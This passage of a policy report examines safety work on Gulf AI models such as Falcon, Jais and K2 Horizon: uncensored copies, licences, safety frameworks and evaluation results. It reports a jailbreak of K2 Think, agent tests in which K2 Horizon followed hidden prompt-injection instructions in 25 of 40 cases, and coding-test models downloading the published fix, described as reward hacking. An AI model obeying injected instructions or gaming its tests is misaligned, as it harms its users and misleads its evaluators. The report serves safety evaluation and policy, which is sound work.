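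The uncensored copies of Falcon 3, a series from December 2024, fit the usual description better because they start from TII's finished chat models. huihui_ai's *falcon3-abliterated* offers them in four sizes, from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters. The largest also has its own page on Hugging Face, huihui-ai's *Falcon3-10B-Instruct-abliterated*. Here are their download counts beside those of two original Jais models, one of them from the page Inception42's *Jais-2-8B-Chat*:

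| Model | Version | Downloads | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3, four sizes | Uncensored | 1,711 in total | 14 June 2026 |
| Falcon 3 10B, on Hugging Face | Uncensored | 71 in the last month | 1 April 2025 |
| Jais 2 8B | Original | 13,406 in the last month | 19 August 2026 |
| Jais 13B chat | Original | 310 in the last month | 18 August 2026 |

Downloads are a poor measure of how much the uncensored copies are used, though they suggest low interest. One person can pass a copy to many others, and an automated system may download the same file repeatedly. The page for the 10-billion-parameter copy also listed six other models built from it, whose downloads are counted separately. The publisher calls its method crude and warns that this copy may return empty answers, so some people who downloaded it may have found it of little use.

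None of the copied models is Arabic-focused. NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct* lists English, French, Spanish and Portuguese as the languages of Falcon 3 7B. According to TII's *Falcon Arabic*, the first Arabic-focused Falcon was a later model built on Falcon 3. Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* reported that this model was not available for download when TII announced it.

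It is less clear whether its successor, Falcon-H1 Arabic, is open-source. TII's *Falcon H1 Arabic* describes it that way, but the launch announcement, published in City AM as *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026), directs users to TII's chat site. There appears to be no public uncensored copy of either Arabic Falcon model.

### No known uncensored Jais

Volunteers publish altered copies of Jais. For example, mradermacher offers *jais-family-2p7b-chat-i1-GGUF*, a set of compressed versions of a small Jais chat model that need less memory, but does not label them uncensored.

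The lack of uncensored copies of the older models may reflect low demand. The lack of such copies of Jais 3 is much weaker evidence, because the model is only about two months old, and none of this is evidence about copies that people have modified and kept private. The lack of uncensored copies of Jais 2 is somewhat more informative, because that model had been public for longer and was popular enough to attract modification.

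### What the licences forbid

The Falcon and Jais licences differ in how they limit use, but none of them forbids removing safeguards:

| Product | Terms | Limits on use | Removing or bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | Allowed |
| Jais 13B, Jais 2, Jais 3 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence; the developers list improper uses separately | Allowed |
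| Falcon 180B | TII licence, 2023 | Acceptable use policy; hosting needs permission | Not mentioned |
| Falcon 2, Falcon 3 | TII licences, 2024 | Acceptable use policy | Not mentioned |
| Falcon mobile app | Terms of use, 2025 | A longer list of banned activities | Bypassing safety systems forbidden |

Apache 2.0 lets people modify, share and sell a model if they keep the legal notices and mark their changes. It does not restrict how they use it. The card for the first Jais chat model nevertheless states that unlawful use is "prohibited", and later Jais documents list improper uses such as hate speech, deception and illegal activity. These lists are not part of the licence, so they are probably closer to advice than to binding terms, though the law still applies.

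The later Falcon licences restrict how the models can be used. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 bans breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others, and defaming, disparaging or harassing people. The Falcon 2 policy has the same bans. Neither policy mentions weapons or cyberattacks in these bans, so both rely on the general ban on illegal use to cover them. The ban on disparaging people, however, could cover a harsh but accurate article about a minister.

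These limits also apply to modified copies. The licences published by TII (2024) require anyone who shares a modified Falcon to include the use restrictions as enforceable terms, mark the files they changed, and credit TII in public statements about the model. TII can update the policy, and users have to follow the latest version. A person could meet all these conditions and still publish an uncensored Falcon 3.

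### How TII could enforce them

If someone used a modified Falcon for fraud, TII could sue for breach of the licence. But it would first have to identify the person and show that they used Falcon, which is difficult when the model runs on a private computer. The copyright licence is also "irrevocable", with no clause that ends it when a user breaks the policy, though a court might still find that the use fell outside the licence. It is also unclear which court would decide, because the model licences do not name a governing law, whereas the app's terms name the law and courts of the UAE.

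Asking a website to take down a copy would be more practical. This would be easiest if the publisher had left out the required notices or restrictions. A takedown would not recover copies that people had already downloaded. A publisher who followed the rules could also object that removing refusals doesn't breach them.

TII has most control where it runs the service itself, because it can suspend app users who try to bypass its safety systems. The 2023 licence for Falcon 180B also required companies to get permission before offering the model to others as a hosted service, so TII could have refused a company that wanted to sell access to an uncensored version. The 2024 licences for Falcon 2 and Falcon 3 dropped this requirement. The Jais models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement.

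A stricter licence would give developers a clearer case for takedowns and might deter companies with a reputation to protect. It would do little to stop criminals, who already risk much heavier penalties than a licensing lawsuit.

### What an uncensored Arabic model would add

The main defence of open release is that the *marginal risk* is low, meaning that an uncensored Arabic model enables little harm beyond what people can already do with other models. On this view, another uncensored model adds little risk if a stronger one already handles Arabic.

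The argument is convincing for the existing Falcon copies, which are old and not built for Arabic. Uncensored general-purpose models are also available, including huihui-ai's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated*, a copy of a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The Jais Team says the original series supports 119 languages and dialects. Some models may not need much modification. In the team's tests, the released version of granite-4.0-h-3b-ar, a small Arabic model, refused only 69% of the harmful AraSafe prompts.

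For Jais 3, the argument depends on the size of the model. The Jais Team tested open models as agents on two sets of harmless Arabic tasks, one on working with files and one on searching the web. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed successfully:

| Size group | File tasks, best Jais 3 | File tasks, best other open model | Search tasks, best Jais 3 | Search tasks, best other open model |
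|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 billion parameters | 38.6 | 0.0 | 45.5 | 27.9 |
| About 7 billion | 45.5 | 0.9 | 44.9 | 39.4 |
| About 32 billion | 71.8 | 78.6 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
| About 375 billion | 64.1 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

Among the larger models, Qwen models matched or beat Jais 3 on both sets. Qwen3.8-27B beat the largest Jais 3, which has about fourteen times as many parameters. Someone who can run a model of that size would gain little on these tasks by choosing an uncensored Jais 3 over an uncensored Qwen.

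Among the small models, however, Jais 3 was far ahead on file tasks, so an uncensored copy could give some added capability to a person limited to a cheap computer. The advantage may be narrow, since the team had trained Jais 3 specifically on Arabic file tasks, and renting a larger computer would remove much of it. The developers also ran these tests themselves, and the tests covered ordinary work. A direct measure of marginal risk would compare uncensored versions of both models on harmful Arabic tasks in a controlled setting.

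If every developer relies on marginal risk, none has a reason to improve its safeguards, because each can point to someone else's model as the stronger one. Developers also have to repeat the comparison with each release. The risk from Jais 2, which completed fewer than 1% of the tasks in either Arabic set, was much easier to dismiss than the risk from Jais 3.

### Does fluency in dialect change the answer?

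A critic could reply that general ability is the wrong comparison, because an Arabic model that writes dialect better could be more dangerous than a stronger general one. A message that claims to come from a cousin in Alexandria would look suspicious in formal Arabic, and a call to violence may be more persuasive in the dialect of the neighbourhood it targets.

The evidence supports only part of this reply. The Jais Team cites a 2026 evaluation by Al Kautsar and colleagues in which models did worse in dialects than in MSA, including when asked to write in a particular dialect. An Arabic-focused model might do better, but building a model for Arabic doesn't guarantee that it will answer in dialect. In SalamahBench, ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak answered almost entirely in MSA, even when the prompts were in dialect.

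The larger gap is that the Arabic tests described so far measure whether models refuse and whether their answers are unsafe, but not whether a message in fluent dialect deceives more people or incites more violence. The critic's main claim is plausible, but these tests do not address it. Local criminals also already write their own dialect well, so they would mainly use a model to produce more messages, and it would help them less than it would help outsiders.

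Removing safeguards probably matters more for incitement than for fraud. A model with its safeguards intact may still write a fraudulent message, because the message can look like an ordinary note from a bank or a relative. The model is more likely to refuse to write a call to attack a religious minority, which is openly harmful.

Researchers could test the fluency part of the argument without making an uncensored model. They could have Jais 3 and a general-purpose model write harmless messages in several dialects, mix these with messages from real people, and ask native speakers which ones a local wrote.

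### Using an uncensored model to train a filter

Uncensored models also have legitimate uses. A safety classifier has to learn from bad answers as well as good ones, and ordinary chat models often refuse to write bad ones. To train FanarGuard, Fatehkia and colleagues generated answers on culturally sensitive subjects using three ordinary models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, along with WizardLM-33B-V1.0-Uncensored, which shares its name with the Falcon copies from 2023.

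An uncensored model that was good at Moroccan or Egyptian Arabic could write examples closer to what people type than FanarGuard's translated ones. This might help most with Moroccan, where the classifier in ArabicDialectSafety did worst. Native speakers would still have to check that the dialect was authentic. A laboratory could make such a model from open weights without publishing it.

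## Work on catastrophic risk in Gulf laboratories

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so its developer needs to know before release what the model could do without them. This matters most for *catastrophic risk*, the risk of mass harm from causes such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

Refusal tests cannot show whether a model could give a weapon-maker useful information once the refusal is gone. *Jais 2* includes an example in which the model declines a plain request to explain how to produce biological and chemical weapons, but the example does not test that capability.

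### What the work consists of

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Work on catastrophic risk has four main parts:

- *Capability tests* measure how much a model could help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. They range from multiple-choice questions to *uplift trials*, which compare how well people do with and without the model's help.
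- Studies of deception and loss of control examine whether a model would mislead its developers, copy itself to other computers or speed up AI research by itself.
- *Thresholds* are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer has to add safeguards or stop.
- Outside evaluation lets people who do not work for the developer run tests or check its conclusions.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is a recent example from outside the Gulf. For biological weapons, Beam's developers combined knowledge tests, agent tasks, refusal tests, an uplift trial and a third-party evaluation. They concluded that Beam adds nothing material to what people can already do with open models. For chemical weapons, they used a multiple-choice test and warned that a high score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make weapons.

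### What G42 and TII promised at Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an AI policy database, lists TII, which develops Falcon, and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, as the two signatories from the Gulf.

The commitments are voluntary but fairly specific. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to release the details before a summit in France in early 2025.

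G42 (2025) met the deadline, announcing its framework on 6 February along with a governance board to oversee it and a commitment to independent audits. The framework sets one threshold for biological threats and another for offensive cybersecurity, such as automated attacks. A model would cross the biological threshold if it enabled a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helped design new weapons that could do much more damage.

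G42's framework has four levels of deployment safeguards and four levels of security, with higher levels for more dangerous models. In its summary, G42 mentions open-source release only at the lowest security level, which is for models without significant security risks. That is a sensible rule, because a downloaded model comes without prompt filtering or monitoring. The summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions, so the framework does little to address loss of control.

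The framework compares well with those of larger companies. METR identified nine elements that such policies have in common, and G42's is one of six that contain all nine. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

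| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Median of twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

G42 came third in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, ahead of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. The researchers disclose that they worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42 write its framework. A document drafted with a grader's help will probably suit that grader's criteria. The researchers also scored only the commitments in the documents, so a company could score well without running any tests.

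All twelve companies scored poorly on defining how much risk they would accept. G42's biological threshold at least describes the person the model would be helping, but G42 would also have to name a test and a score before outsiders could check whether a model had crossed it.

Two web searches found no later version of the framework, so G42 may not have revised it since 2025. By its own timetable, the framework entered its final phase, for continuous improvement and outside collaboration, in February 2026. G42 also promised annual transparency reports, and the first should have been due by about then. The summary does not name the models G42 has assessed, and a transparency report would be the natural place to do so.

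TII missed the deadline for publishing a framework. In December 2025, about ten months after the summit in France, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among six signatories that had not published one. Stelling's team names the same six. Whether TII has published a framework since then is unconfirmed.

A framework would be especially useful at TII because the institute releases its models' weights. When TII signed the commitments, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said it was committed to making its models open-source, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). A company that runs its model as a service can add safeguards if it discovers a dangerous ability after launch, but TII would have to discover the ability before releasing the weights.

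### K2 Think

MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind Jais, is not one of the signatories, but its Institute of Foundation Models builds some of the most capable open models in the region. These include K2 Horizon, which the Jais Team adapted to make Jais 3.

MBZUAI released an earlier model, K2 Think, with G42 on 9 September 2025. It had 32 billion parameters and was designed for reasoning. The developers tested its safety in four areas, scoring it from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.89 for staying safe over a conversation, 0.83 for refusing high-risk content, 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. The overall average was 0.75.

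Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI reported a jailbreak of K2 Think within hours of its release, according to *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (Çıtak, 2025). The model had blocked his first attempt. SecurityWeek also reported the jailbreak. One researcher's success shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how often they would fail or whether the answers could have caused serious harm. The developers' own score for jailbreak resistance had already indicated a weakness.

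K2 Think came out seven months after G42 published its framework, when the timetable called for red-teaming exercises. G42's summary does not name the models it covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone measured K2 Think against the thresholds. The same is true of Jais. Inception, which G42 owned at the time, helped release the first Jais models in 2023, but the safety evaluation in *Jais 3* does not mention the framework.

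### K2 Horizon as a chatbot

K2 Horizon is a set of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The paper describing them, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), contains the most detailed safety evaluation of any Gulf model discussed here. However, it lists biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear uplift, deception, persuasion and "other frontier risks" as out of scope.

The chat tests consist of 88 English tasks with up to 200 prompts each. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the answers. The largest model scored 0.976 for refusing ordinary harmful requests, and the smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, scored 0.873.

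K2 Horizon's average score for jailbreak resistance was 0.918, down from 0.967 for K2-V2, the institute's previous model, so the shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled. But K2 Horizon answered many more harmless requests, and the score for avoiding over-refusal rose from 0.637 to 0.800. The team describes this as a trade-off and advises against calling either model safer on the basis of one number.

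Among direct requests for harm, K2 Horizon did worst on help with cyberattacks, scoring 0.760. K2 Think had also done worst on cybersecurity and data protection. The institute's models have thus been weak in this area more than once, but their scores come from different sets of tests and cannot be compared to measure progress.

The evaluation also covers risks that a foreign laboratory might miss. One set of prompts contains requests for harmful help involving the UAE's government bodies, royal family, charities and critical infrastructure. K2 Horizon refused 99.5% of them, compared with 96.0% for two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team suggests that the other models did not recognise some of the requests as harmful. Testers at Gulf laboratories are well placed to do this kind of work and could extend it to Arabic.

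### K2 Horizon as an agent

The results are much worse when the model can act. The team connected K2 Horizon and three other models to the same software, which let the models use a browser, run code and change files inside a sealed test environment. The models received 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones. In some malicious tasks, the user openly asked for harm. In others, the user's request was innocent but a web page or file contained hostile instructions, an attack called *indirect prompt injection*.

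The table gives the share of malicious tasks in which the model provided usable help toward the harmful goal (calculated from the published rates), and the share of harmless tasks it completed:

| Tasks | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct malicious requests (194) | 34.0% | 22.7% | 25.3% | 34.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection (40) | 62.5% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
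| All malicious tasks (254) | 41.7% | 28.4% | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Harmless tasks completed (57) | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

(The total includes 20 tasks in which the request became harmful over several turns. The team warns against ranking models on those.)

K2 Horizon gave usable help in 106 of the 254 malicious tasks. It followed hostile instructions hidden in other material in 25 of 40 cases, and 22 of those fell into the most serious category. These figures mostly cover ordinary crimes, such as exposing private data, so they do not measure the risk of mass harm. But they show that a model may refuse nearly every harmful question in a chat and still carry out harmful tasks.

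The K2 Team calls the cause "shallow safety", meaning that the model recognises words associated with attacks better than harmful actions. It refused 84.3% of openly malicious requests in a general category, but only 30.0% of those involving files and 23.1% of those involving malicious code. The result for files was avoidable, since GLM-5.2, another open model, refused 85.0% of the same file tasks.

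The largest model withheld usable help in 58.3% of malicious tasks, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter version's 59.1%, so making the model larger did not solve the problem. But the smaller version also completed far fewer harmless tasks (66.7% compared with 86.0%), and the team attributes some of its apparent safety to a lack of ability.

These results may be too favourable, because the attacks did not adapt to the model's responses. GPT-4o, which judged most of the agent tasks, may also have missed unsafe behaviour, as it missed most of the unsafe answers in ASAS. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-4o judged Arabic chat answers in ASAS but saw complete records of the agents' actions here.

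The team concludes that its results do not support unattended use of any K2 Horizon model as an agent. It recommends human approval for important actions, tight limits on access to files and code, and defences against hidden instructions. This is good advice, but the weights are available under Apache 2.0, so people who download them are not required to follow it.

The same openness would let outsiders run the missing tests. The team has released the training data, the code and 380 intermediate versions of the models. Researchers could use these versions to find out when a dangerous ability appeared during training, which would be impossible with most models.

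### What changes in Jais 3

Jais 3 starts from the finished K2 Horizon models, so it may share their weaknesses. The Jais Team's further training could have reduced or worsened them, but the team tested its agents only on harmless tasks.

Those harmless tests show that the models' abilities have grown quickly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a Linux terminal, the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 completed 0.7% and the largest Jais 3 completed 73.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 completed 80.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 88.0%. On MCPMark, which tests how well models use software tools, the largest Jais 3 completed 68.5% of the tasks, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 5.

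Hidden instructions seem the most urgent practical gap. The Jais Team built its Arabic file test around documents such as tender notices, government circulars and financial statements, and an office using Jais 3 would give it similar files from strangers. If the model obeys hostile text in an Arabic PDF as often as K2 Horizon obeyed it in English, the office would be at risk from the first such PDF it gave the model. The team could add hostile instructions to some of its test files and count how often the model follows them.

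The Jais Team also noticed that, on a coding test, models with internet access tried to download the published fix instead of writing their own. The team cut off their access to keep the scores fair. This behaviour is far from loss of control, but it is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. The K2 Team included a reward hacking audit in its own evaluation, so the institute is doing some work on a problem related to loss of control, although the safety tests did not cover deception.

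Neither the K2 Team nor the Jais Team lists a separate safety group among its contributors. The K2 Team groups contributors under data, training, evaluation, inference and management, and the Jais Team uses similar headings. The people who ran the safety tests presumably appear under evaluation. MBZUAI researchers publish on safety elsewhere, including work by Aziz and colleagues on strengthening refusals. That work concerns whether a model refuses rather than how dangerous it could be.

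### HUMAIN and QCRI

HUMAIN and QCRI are also absent from METR's list of all twenty companies that had signed by the end of 2025, including four that joined after the summit. HUMAIN did not exist in May 2024, and QCRI is a research institute rather than a company, so it is unsurprising that neither was an original signatory. Either could still publish a framework voluntarily.

HUMAIN's position is complicated because its largest known model, humain-m3, was built by MiniMax. MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, but METR lists it with TII among the companies that had not published a framework. The safety training that HUMAIN planned for humain-m3 would be worthwhile but would not measure what the model could do without its refusals. MiniMax's own M3 model completed 65.2% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in the Jais Team's tests. If humain-m3 is closely related to M3, as the name suggests, it needs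 capability tests much more than ALLaM 7B, which completed none of the tasks.

QCRI's best-documented safety work, on FanarGuard and AraSafe, concerns harmful answers and cultural fit. SalamahBench includes prompts about weapons of mass destruction and covers both Fanar and ALLaM, but outsiders ran the test, and it measures unsafe answers rather than dangerous abilities. The 27-billion-parameter Fanar 2 also has little ability to act as an agent, scoring no higher than 12.1% on any of the Jais Team's agent tests.

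The evidence that work is missing is stronger for some laboratories than for others. The evidence on frameworks comes from METR's list of signatories and the matching list by Stelling's team. K2 Horizon's developers state what they did not test. Those sources and the two searches for a newer G42 framework do not cover research papers by TII, HUMAIN or QCRI, or any Gulf laboratory's spending on safety. Any of those three laboratories may have studied dangerous capabilities without appearing in these records.

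### Gulf governments and international safety work

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both nominated members of the panel that advised on the first *International AI Safety Report*. The report, which a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, summarises research on the risks of advanced AI. Panel membership gave both governments a say in the summary, but did not involve testing their countries' models.

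Gulf states were absent from the international groups more closely involved in testing. Freshfields lists ten countries and the European Union as signatories of the Seoul Declaration, an agreement between governments at the same summit, and none is in the Gulf. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024, had nine countries and the European Union as founding members, also none from the Gulf. Membership may have changed since then.

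The outside evaluator METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has piloted assessments of severe risks. G42 says METR advised it on the framework, which is different from testing a model. A Gulf laboratory could invite METR or a foreign safety institute to test its next large model before release, and the result would be more credible than another internal evaluation.

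### Should this be a low priority?

Developers of smaller models can reasonably argue that catastrophic risk is mainly a problem for frontier companies. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the newer of the Swiss open models that Neuwinger's team tested, makes this argument. The model's developers did not test whether it would help with biological or nuclear weapons, because an attacker working at home would lack the equipment or materials. They write that such tests matter for frontier models but are "not a primary concern" for a medium-sized open model.

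The argument applies to several Gulf models. Falcon-H1 34B never scored above 10.7% on the Jais Team's agent tests, and ALLaM 7B never reached 1%. A laboratory with a small safety team and a model like these would probably protect more people by fixing the model's refusals in Arabizi or its answers about self-harm than by working on catastrophic risk.

Computing power also supports the case, though less strongly. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters it uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. The largest K2 Horizon uses about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from about 17 trillion tokens before post-training:

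6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. By this estimate, the largest K2 Horizon model used about a quarter of that amount. The 32-billion-parameter version used nearly half, because it applies all its parameters to every token and was trained on more text. A similar model trained with a little over twice as much computation would exceed the threshold.

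Gulf laboratories may well get a large amount of computing power. In May 2025, G42, OpenAI and other companies announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi. However, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, so its size is a poor guide to how much computing power local laboratories will have.

Compute thresholds also miss differences in what models are good at. The K2 Team reports that its largest model's main gap is in expert-level science, so the model is less likely to contribute much to biological weapons. It ranks first or second among the five open models the team compared on most coding and agent tests, and its refusals are weakest for cyberattacks. The argument for treating K2 Horizon and Jais 3 as low priority is therefore least convincing for cyber capability, and testing should start there.

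Qwen models perform as well or better on ordinary work, but the developers have not repeated that comparison for weapons or serious cyberattacks, so it does not show that the marginal risk is low. Stelling and colleagues also warn that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure their risks only against competitors.

Apertus's developers consider some weapons tests a low priority, but they removed the refusals from copies of their model and asked these copies for help with other weapons. None of the answers they examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added to what is already on the web. The models also refused less often in the one low-resource language tested, which is a good reason for Gulf developers to include dialect and Arabizi in their tests.

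MBZUAI could remove the refusals from the largest K2 Horizon and Jais 3 models in a secure laboratory, run standard biological, chemical and cyber tests, and compare the results with those of a Qwen model treated the same way. This would cost much less than an uplift trial. If the Gulf models did no better, a short published summary would be enough. If they did better, the institute would have reason to pay for an uplift trial and to delay releasing its next model's weights until the trial was finished.
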